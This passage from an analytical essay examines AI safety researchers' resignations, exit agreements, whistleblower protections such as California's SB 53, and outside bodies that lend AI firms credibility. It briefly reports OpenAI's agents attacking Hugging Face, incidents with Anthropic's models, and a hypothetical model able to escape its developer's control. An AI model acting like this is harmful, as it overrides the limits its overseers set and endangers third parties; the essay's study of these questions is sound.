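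Hirschman also noticed that exit gives little protection against some harms. Someone who dislikes a brand of toothpaste can avoid it by buying another. But a researcher who thinks her company could cause a catastrophe is in just as much danger after she resigns, and can no longer work to prevent it from inside.

### Who is left behind

Suppose a group of 100 employees includes 30 safety advocates. Ten of the advocates leave, and the company replaces them with ten people, one of whom is an advocate. The advocates' share of the group falls from 30% to 21%. The table shows how the result changes with who leaves and whom the company hires. All the numbers, here and in the table, are invented.

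| Who leaves | Advocates among the ten replacements | Advocates afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ten advocates | 1 | 21 |
| Ten advocates | 3 | 23 |
| Ten advocates | 10 | 30 |
| Ten people chosen at random | 1 | 28 on average |

Ordinary turnover does little damage, because most of the people who leave are not advocates. The share of advocates falls quickly only when they are much more likely to leave than their colleagues. If another ten advocates resigned and the company hired in the same way, only 12 would remain. The company could prevent the fall by hiring only advocates, if it were willing to.

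The fall from 30% to 21% could matter more than it looks if a norm needs a minimum share of committed people, as some experiments suggest. The people who resign over safety may also be the ones who used to object first, in which case the 20 who remain could each be waiting for someone else to object.

But a resignation can also persuade people. If it changed the minds of nine of the 79 employees who weren't advocates, the share of advocates would return to 30%. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had earlier worked at OpenAI. He said he took note when members of its safety team left, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He did not say their example made him resign, and he stayed in the industry for about two more years.

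### How many safety staff leave

Outsiders can't calculate a turnover rate for safety staff at the leading AI companies. They would need to know how many each company employed, how many left, and how many of their colleagues in other jobs left over the same period. The public evidence consists of lists of names and a few estimates.

*La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas*, in the Uruguayan newspaper El Observador, counts 12 departures with public warnings from the founding of Anthropic to Coxon's resignation. Eight were from OpenAI in 2024. The newspaper separates these 12 from the departures of Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, who did not give safety as their reason for leaving OpenAI, and of two researchers whom OpenAI dismissed.

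This count covers public statements, not safety staff, so it includes Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran hardware and robotics at OpenAI and resigned over its agreement with the Pentagon, and Coxon, who had spent nearly all his time making models more capable. It treats Anthropic's founders as a single departure and leaves out the cases of Miles Brundage and Zoë Hitzig, described below.

People who leave quietly don't appear on such lists. Alberto Romero argues in *The Singularity Paradox* that the press reports on researchers who move from one AI company to another and mostly ignores those who give up on the industry. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, Coxon left OpenAI without a public warning and moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. Few people would have known why he left OpenAI if he hadn't resigned a second time.

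The best-known estimate comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024. He told Fortune that August that departures had cut the company's staff working on artificial general intelligence safety from about 30 to about 16. If he was right, nearly half of the group had left within months, a share close to that in the invented example above. But he had already left the company when he gave the figure, and the total depends on whose work counts as safety.

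### Eight departures compared

The next table compares the main cases. Its last column lists later events, which the departure did not necessarily cause.

| Who left | Stated reason | Company's response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google, December 2020 | Says Google fired her after a dispute over a research paper | Said she had resigned | Staff protest, an apology from the chief executive and new procedures |
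| Margaret Mitchell, Google, February 2021 | Google dismissed her | Said she had moved confidential files out of the company | She joined Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's founders, OpenAI, 2020–2021 | Safety was not the priority when it mattered | Wished them well | A new competitor |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had come second to products | Agreed that it had more to do | OpenAI closed his team and set up a board safety committee |
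| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Wanted more freedom to publish | Supported his decision | OpenAI broke up his team |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Pressure to set aside what matters most | Little public comment | Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Did not answer one news organisation's request for comment | No change publicly linked to her resignation |
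| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI companies are gambling with people's lives | The chief executive mostly agreed | Leaders of rival companies called for slower development |

### The dispute at Google

Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In November 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper about the dangers of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper. She wrote that if Google would not meet them, she would agree on a leaving date after her holiday.

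Google answered that it accepted Gebru's resignation immediately. It also objected to an email to colleagues in which she had criticised its diversity efforts. Gebru maintains that she never resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had ignored relevant work and that the company respected her decision to leave.

Whichever description is fairer, both sides agree that she had set conditions for staying. This was roughly the kind of threat that Hirschman expected to strengthen voice, but it gave Google an opportunity to end her employment at once. Such a threat works only if the company would rather meet the demand than lose the employee.

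More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that the episode had made some staff question their place at the company. In February 2021 Google announced changes to how it handled sensitive departures and reviewed research, and it dismissed Mitchell the same month. According to press reports, she had been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

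Google made procedural concessions, but its Ethical AI team lost both its leaders. Both kept working on AI ethics. Gebru founded an independent research institute, where no employer could ask her to withdraw a paper, and Mitchell joined the AI company Hugging Face. The dispute also showed outsiders that Google was prepared to stop its own ethics researchers from publishing under its name.

### New platforms outside OpenAI

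Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. According to El Observador, one of them, Benjamin Mann, later said that when the decisive moment came, they felt safety was not the priority. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei made the case for exit over voice, saying it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to go and carry out your own.

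Anthropic gave its founders far more power than any team inside OpenAI could have had. Its stock market flotation in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion, more than OpenAI's most recent private valuation, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Its founders could set safety policy without having to persuade sceptical managers. But they also created a rival that OpenAI now has to race, and nobody can know whether OpenAI would have been more careful if they had stayed.

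Anthropic also gave later dissenters another place to work. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks to do similar research. A move like his lowers the share of advocates at one company and raises it at the other. This is good for safety if the more careful company leads and the others follow its example, but bad if the least careful company is most likely to cause a disaster, because that company loses its critics.

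Leike's post gave outsiders an account of OpenAI's priorities from someone who had led one of its main safety projects. Later that month, the board created a safety and security committee. The timing suggests criticism played some part, though OpenAI did not say so. The committee did not help Leike's own team, which OpenAI had already closed.

Miles Brundage's resignation that October was much less accusatory, because his warning about artificial general intelligence applied to every leading developer. OpenAI said it supported his decision to continue his policy research elsewhere. He later founded an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Leaving mainly changed where he did his policy work, and it put little pressure on OpenAI in particular.

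### Two resignations in one week

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter that said "the world is in peril". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported that the safety team constantly faced pressures to set aside what matters most. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* includes a longer, broader passage, in which Sharma wrote that he had seen in himself, in the organisation and throughout society how hard it is to act on one's values.

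The Decoder interpreted Sharma's departure as connected to Anthropic's growing commercial interests, but El Observador points out that he gave no concrete examples. Without an example, it was hard for anyone to ask Anthropic to reverse a particular decision. Later that month the company narrowed its promise to pause development, so his resignation letter evidently did not push it towards stricter commitments.

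Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the same week and was much more specific. In an essay for The New York Times, she objected to advertising in ChatGPT. As Scripps News reported, she argued that users had told the chatbot about medical fears and relationship problems, creating an "archive of human candor". A company that sold advertising on top of that archive would have a reason to keep people talking and to influence them in ways nobody understands well. OpenAI had said in January that advertisements would not affect ChatGPT's answers.

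Hitzig's resignation did not stop the advertising, but she raised concerns that outsiders could check, which Sharma's letter did not. A regulator could examine whether OpenAI rewards staff for increasing the time people spend with ChatGPT, or whether ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew attention even though his complaints were general. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces much of what he wrote. He said that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030.

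Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Leike's had 6.1 million and Sharma's roughly 1 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Both men were more senior than Coxon, and Lichtenberg considers Leike's message nearly identical to his. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks the circumstances made the difference. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and thinks the attack on Hugging Face and AI's recent breakthroughs in mathematics had dried the ground by September. If so, advocates who want to be heard should consider when to resign as carefully as what to say, though Lambert thinks Coxon did not foresee the response.

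Coxon's warning contained little new information about Anthropic's conduct. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but worried that it would later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Coxon also rejects the label "whistleblower", since he was only repeating in public what researchers said in private.

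That repetition still led others to speak. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believe, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe AI could cause human extinction and that more senior employees are more concerned. Nolan (2026) emphasised in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that both made these statements while still working at the company.

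Hubinger and Marks supported only parts of Coxon's warning. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe, but also that it was trying its best and that the risk from present models was low. Lichtenberg counts Joe Benton as a third supporter at Anthropic, but Benton had already left for METR in late August.

Coxon's resignation seems to have made employees inside the companies more willing to speak up. In *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, Isaac and Conger report that one Anthropic employee wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public." Six people told them that some AI workers were now urging top executives to pause development. The shippers who left Nigeria's railway stopped complaining to it, whereas Coxon's colleagues complained more after he left. A resignation may have this effect when many of those who remain already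 agree and have been waiting for somebody to say so.

Executives also responded quickly. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower development. Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reports that Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He said Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and was criticising the industry as a whole. That reading is generous, because Coxon's post said neither company was acting responsibly.

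It is hard to say how much of this the resignation caused. More than a thousand AI workers had asked for ways to slow development in July, and OpenAI had paused some training in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident involving its own models in the week Coxon resigned. His post probably affected the timing and the size of the audience more than it changed the executives' opinions. It did not deter investors from Anthropic's flotation two months later.

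Supporters of faster AI development suspected a coordinated campaign for regulations that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon said he decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. Researchers at non-profit groups quickly spread his statements, which shows that he had allies with an interest in publicity but has no bearing on whether he described his colleagues accurately. Hubinger and Marks provide much better evidence of that.

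Critics also asked about his money. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so he gave them up. He kept his shares in OpenAI. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reported that at Stanford University in November he called them "blood money" and explained that he liked money. Days later he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations. The shares weakened his moral standing more than his argument, because the slowdown he wanted would probably have reduced their value.

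### The argument over staying or leaving

At Stanford, Coxon said he was not sure he had been right to leave and might go back. He was not convinced that he was having more effect outside than he would have had by staying and doing safety research. He had moved to safety research at Anthropic only a week before he resigned.

One reason for safety advocates to stay is that researchers inside an AI company can study unreleased models and object to a plan before the company announces it. If they leave, the company may give their jobs to people who care less about safety, as in the example of the 100 employees. Hubinger and Marks showed that employees can sometimes warn the public without resigning. Both still worked at Anthropic, so readers could not attribute their warnings to a grievance against a former employer, which arguably made the warnings more persuasive.

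However, few employees can count on such a tolerant response. Hubinger and Marks hold senior positions, and their chief executive publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had said. A junior researcher at a company whose leaders dismiss such concerns would take a much bigger risk. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most eminent researchers, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

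Whether to resign also depends on the employee's job. Someone who studies how to detect deception in models contributes mainly to safety, while someone in pretraining makes the next model more capable and has to weigh any good she does in meetings against that. A friend of Coxon's had urged him to give up pretraining for this reason while he was at OpenAI. Resignation is therefore easier to justify from a job like Coxon's than from one like Hubinger's, unless the company would immediately replace the person with someone just as good.

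Critics of staying add that employing safety staff makes a company look respectable, even if it ignores their advice. Customers, officials and new recruits may assume that a company with well-known safety researchers listens to them. Romero writes that some of those who leave have realised they were not the "good guys" but "useful idiots".

The charge of lending a company undeserved respectability is strongest against a prominent researcher who has lost every important argument there and says nothing about it in public. It is weaker against Hubinger, who said publicly that his employer had no plan for the problem his team works on. But even public criticism can help a company's image, because a company that allows it looks honest. A researcher who wants to avoid lending such respectability could ask what the company has changed because of her advice, and consider leaving if she can't think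 of anything.

Hirschman had a similar worry about American officials who opposed the Vietnam War and stayed in government. Drawing on an account by James Thomson, a former White House official, he described how colleagues gave these dissenters a recognised role as the people who always raised doubts. This eased the dissenters' consciences and made everyone else feel that the government had heard both sides, but it also made the objections predictable and easy to discount. A safety researcher who is always invited to give the cautious view before a launch, but never delays one, may be in the same position.

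The officials also believed that things would be worse without them. Hirschman saw that this belief can grow stronger as an organisation deteriorates, because the more harm it might do, the more important it seems to have a decent person inside. An advocate who reasons this way can always find grounds to stay. To guard against this, she could write down in advance what would make her leave, such as the company releasing a model that had failed a test she considered essential, and give a copy to someone outside the company.

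Coxon asked other researchers to "call for different conditions", which is voice. He did not tell them to resign. In November he claimed that AI companies talk about slowing down only to appease their employees and avoid a "mass exodus". That is one former employee's opinion, but if he is right, the employees who could still leave have considerable power over their companies. Their power would be greatest if they agreed on a demand and threatened to leave together, because a company can fairly easily replace researchers one at a time.

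## Contracts, reporting channels and legal protection for staff who speak up

An employee worried about a dangerous model can tell her manager, use an internal reporting channel, go to the board, report to a regulator or tell the public. Her legal protection is different for each option, and a contract she signed years earlier may limit what she can disclose.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it. He refused, although according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, a stake in the company he had already earned.

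Many employers offer departing staff extra money for signing such a promise, and someone who declines is no worse off than before. Under OpenAI's terms, an employee who refused could lose pay she had already earned, which could be most of her savings.

Vox reported the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, including a ban on mentioning that the agreements existed. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision allowing it to do so. Within days the company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their non-disparagement promises.

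Sayidali and colleagues attribute this reversal to media coverage; no court or regulator forced it. They think the law would have given Kokotajlo little protection. Someone leaving a company that journalists follow less closely might well have lost the money.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

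- Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
- They should give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They should support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

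The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because each employee would have to judge whether the other processes had failed. Someone who judged badly could reveal a security weakness or help a rival. But if staff can never go public, a company can set up a reporting channel, ignore every report and still keep the problem secret. As a compromise, the signatories offered that staff should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed.

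### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. They work fairly well for an accountant who finds false invoices. But a tester who thinks a new model could help someone build a weapon may not be able to name a law the company is breaking.

Sayidali and colleagues consider an employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. It is unclear whether the law would have protected her. A federal statute protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government. Private-sector staff are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and AI safety warnings mostly don't fall into these categories.

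The law protects an employee who reports a broken rule, but usually not one who says there ought to be a rule. This gap matters especially for norm entrepreneurs, who often object to conduct that no rule yet forbids.

California narrowed the gap in September 2025 by passing SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so staff can now report some broken company safety promises as violations of the law. It also lets certain employees report some dangers that break no law.

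### Following a concern through a Californian company

Suppose a tester at a large developer in California finds that a model can escape the company's control, thinks the planned safeguards are too weak, and tells her manager. The law forbids the company from retaliating against her if she has reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

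*California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's full-text copy, defines a catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

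The tester's concern probably qualifies if she can show that the possible harm is large enough. A colleague who thinks a chatbot encourages self-harm would have more difficulty, because the deaths would occur in separate incidents and the chatbot would not be doing any of the three things the law lists. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count either, however large it is. It also warns that people may stay silent because they can't calculate whether a new kind of risk crosses the threshold.

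If the manager does nothing, the tester can use an anonymous internal channel, which SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to provide. The company must update her every month on its investigation and what it has done. Employees often stay silent because they believe speaking up changes nothing, and these updates could help with that.

Anonymity may not last, however. If only four people saw the test results, the manager can probably guess who complained. LawAI also found that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If she was sincere but had weak grounds, and the company discovers who she is, she may have no claim under this part of the law.

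Her report then goes to the company's officers and directors, who must receive the disclosures and the company's responses at least once a quarter. Any officer or director she accuses of wrongdoing is excluded. This improves on relying on a chance conversation, which is how an OpenAI board member learned of the missed safety review in India. But a company can train and release a model in under three months, and the law doesn't oblige directors to act on what they read.

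The tester doesn't have to wait for the board, because SB 53 also protects reports to California's attorney general or a federal authority, and a company can't use a contract to prevent them. The attorney general may pass a report on to the governor, legislators or other agencies. But LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

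SB 53 does not protect an employee who takes her concerns to a journalist or an outside safety evaluator. The company could dismiss her for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and she would need some other law to challenge the dismissal.

### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53 protects an employee who reports catastrophic risk only if they are a "covered employee", defined as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and some thefts of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

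Nobody knows yet how many people this includes. LawAI's broad reading covers anyone with some responsibility for information security, which might be a substantial share of the staff. The narrowest reading covers only members of the safety team who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and until then an employee who wants to speak up has to guess whether the law protects her. Jacob Coxon, who worked mostly on pretraining, might not have qualified for most of his career.

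The law does not cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to attack models in search of faults. It also applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two such companies from public information, OpenAI and xAI.

According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill was broader, protecting "an employee" who reported a critical risk, whatever their job. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, was also critical overall, but welcomed the secure channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights.

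One argument for the final wording is that people who manage serious risks are well placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. Another is that California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees when they report a violation, and SB 53 has added to the violations they can report. For example, any employee can now tell the attorney general that her company has misled the public about its safety framework.

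This works well for broken promises, but not for dangers the framework never mentioned. An engineer outside the safety team may be the first to notice such a danger, and she has the weakest protection if she reports it. She can take it to a covered colleague, but then depends on the colleague's willingness to pursue it.

### New York, Europe and Congress

Other laws make different choices about whom to protect and what they may report.

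| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks, and violations of SB 53's transparency rules | In force since January 2026 |
| California's general law | All employees | Violations of the law, including SB 53 | In force |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Violations, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | In force |
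| EU AI Act, Article 87 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Violations of the AI Act | In force since August 2026 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, and contractors | Security weaknesses, violations, and failures to deal with specific dangers | Still a bill in November 2026 |

New York's general law offers the strongest protection of any American law already in force to someone who reports a danger that isn't illegal. It has no 50-victim threshold, and LawAI notes that it covers significant harm to even one person.

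New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, it will require large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents. The main benefit for staff may be indirect. Once a company has a legal duty to report an incident, an employee who reveals that it failed to do so is reporting a violation, and whistleblower laws already protect such reports.

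New York isn't waiting for the Act to encourage reporting. In September 2026, attorney general Letitia James urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to violations of the Act. The directive can protect people who go public, for example if they reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. This protection is close to the last principle in the Right to Warn letter.

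Article 87 of the EU's AI Act covers only reports of violations. But the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may be a violation. This makes the gap in protection smaller in Europe than in most American states, though an engineer in San Francisco can't count on European law to protect her job.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June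 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass.

S. 1792 would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger involves nothing illegal. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have applied this standard to government employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. The bill would also prevent companies from using contracts to force disputes into private arbitration. An employee who won could get her job back and twice her lost pay, according to Legisletter.

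Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) describes a British government consultation on whether the list of wrongdoing in existing whistleblowing law covers risks from AI. The consultation also asks whether the law discourages people from going to regulators, because they have to meet a higher standard of truth with a regulator than when they complain to their employer.

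### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, opposed the plan Altman had announced in October 2025 to let ChatGPT produce erotica for adults. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 after a leave of absence (Thubron, 2026, *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*).

OpenAI accused Beiermeister of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She told the Wall Street Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports that the company said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised". Beiermeister had criticized the product, and an OpenAI advisory council on well-being had also asked the company to reconsider it.

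The suspicious timing is weak evidence, because anybody whose job involves objecting to products will have objected to something shortly before being dismissed. Better evidence would be a comparison with how OpenAI treated similar complaints against executives who had supported the product. OpenAI holds those records and has good reasons not to release them, including the complainants' privacy. Both accounts could also be partly true, if a company investigates a critic for conduct it would overlook in somebody else.

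SB 53 tries to make it easier for employees to win retaliation cases. The employee first has to show that retaliation for a protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. It doesn't have to be the only reason or the main one. The company then has to show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This standard is considerably higher, so the employee wins if the evidence about the company's motives is evenly balanced at that stage.

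The rule would probably not have helped Beiermeister. She objected to a product that lets adults read erotica, and Sayidali and colleagues add that she had raised child-safety concerns. These concerns are serious, but they do not fit SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. She would instead have had to show that she had reported a violation of some law.

A dispute in October 2026 came closer to the dangers the law was written to address. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after an investigation, saying they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

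Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He had also spent months warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Balesni understood OpenAI to be implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, and that he denied leaking it.

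OpenAI replied that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which the company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI declined to discuss the details, so outsiders can't tell whether what the researchers shared was dangerous or merely embarrassing.

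If the researchers relied on SB 53, the result could depend on which conversations led to dismissal. Korbak's warnings to colleagues with authority over him may have been protected if they concerned a catastrophic risk. His conversations with METR probably were not, because the law's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators. OpenAI could argue that it would have dismissed him for the METR conversations alone. A company could therefore have a defence against claims by staff whose job includes talking to evaluators.

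Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may frighten other employees. Wang wrote that the message to those still at OpenAI was that they could be next "without being told why". A company with a legitimate reason could reduce this fear by giving the dismissed person written reasons and letting an independent reviewer see the evidence. Under SB 53, a judge deciding whether to grant a temporary order must consider whether retaliation would frighten other covered employees.

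Court cases may eventually show how well these protections work. A former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued the company in California, claiming it fired him after he repeatedly warned about safety and bias in its Grok chatbot, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

### Whether protection makes people speak

Evidence from other industries suggests that retaliation is common. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and were publicly named, 82% said they had been dismissed, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. The risk is probably lower for an ordinary complaint, because a company has less reason to punish someone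 whose concern it can quietly fix.

A right to sue may not reduce that risk much if employees rarely win. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, uses much the same burden of proof as SB 53. The legal scholar Richard Moberly examined its first three years in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) and found that only 3.6% of employees won at the first stage. Some of the others may have had weak claims or settled. But Moberly found that many lost because officials decided the law didn't cover them or what they had reported, and so never applied the favourable burden of proof. The uncertainty about who is a "covered employee" could cause the same problem in California.

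The odds of winning can be added to the earlier formula for speaking up. In one of its invented examples, an employee valued speaking up at 6, while a 10% chance of losing a job worth 100, plus the time involved, made the cost 11. Suppose that a successful lawsuit would give her back 80 of the 100. If she wins with probability q, her cost is

C = 1 + 10% × (100 − 80q)

With a 4% chance of winning, the cost is still about 10.7, so she stays silent. She speaks up only if she thinks her chance is above about 63%. A law can also help by making the company less likely to dismiss her. However, LawAI notes that California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the main deterrent is the prospect of paying damages.

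Rewards may have a larger effect. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim a share of the money it recovers. This applies especially often in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health-care fraud may also be easier for staff to see, so rewards might not explain the whole difference.

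Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers rewards to whistleblowers. A reward for AI safety warnings would be hard to design, because a warning that prevents a disaster recovers no money from which to pay it. Rewards might also encourage exaggerated reports and make colleagues doubt the motives of people who would have spoken up anyway.

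## Outside institutions that lend a company credibility

Customers, officials and job applicants can't observe an AI company's safety work, and employees who describe it in public may lose their jobs. Outsiders therefore judge a company partly by who is willing to associate with it. A credibility-lending institution is one whose association with a company makes outsiders more willing to trust the company's claims. Ethics councils, industry bodies, trusts, evaluators and auditors can all lend credibility in this way.

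### What each side gains

The outside institution usually gets something it could not easily get alone. An evaluator gets access to unreleased models, a campaign group gets a chance to influence the companies it criticises, and some institutions get most of their budget this way. The company gains trust, which can help it win customers, recruit researchers or persuade lawmakers not to regulate it.

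Lending a company credibility in return for access and influence can be a fair exchange. The public needs someone to see what happens inside AI companies, and a careful company needs a way to prove that it is careful. But the company tends to benefit first, because it can announce a partnership on the day it begins, while the institution may need years to find out whether it has any influence.

An institution that vouches for a careless company damages its own reputation if something goes wrong. This gives it a reason to be selective, but the reason is weaker if its members fund it, since expelling a member means losing income.

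### When membership is informative

Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, and then learns that it belongs to a safety body. If c is the share of careful companies that can join and k is the share of careless ones, and every company that can join does so, then

P(careful, given membership) = c / (c + k)

| Invented body | Careful companies that join | Careless companies that join | Chance that a member is careful | Chance that a non-member is careful |
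|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to join | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Hard to join if careless | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |

Knowing that a company belongs to the easy body raises the probability that it is careful from 50% to only 53%, although 90% of careful companies belong. Staying out hurts a company's reputation more than joining helps it, so companies have a reason to join even if they expect no admiration for it.

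Joining an outside body lends a company credibility if careless companies find it harder to join than careful ones do. Inspections make joining harder for careless companies because they have more to hide, while a pledge is about equally easy for both to sign.

The formula treats a company's carefulness as fixed, but a good institution might also make its members more careful. To test this, researchers have to compare how members and non-members change over time, and older industries have much longer records for this comparison than AI does.

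### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association later set up Responsible Care, a programme that committed member companies to codes of practice on pollution and safety. In the programme's first decade, members mostly reported their own progress, and the association did not expel companies for failing to meet the codes.

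The management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They took the toxic releases that plants had to report to the government, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry.

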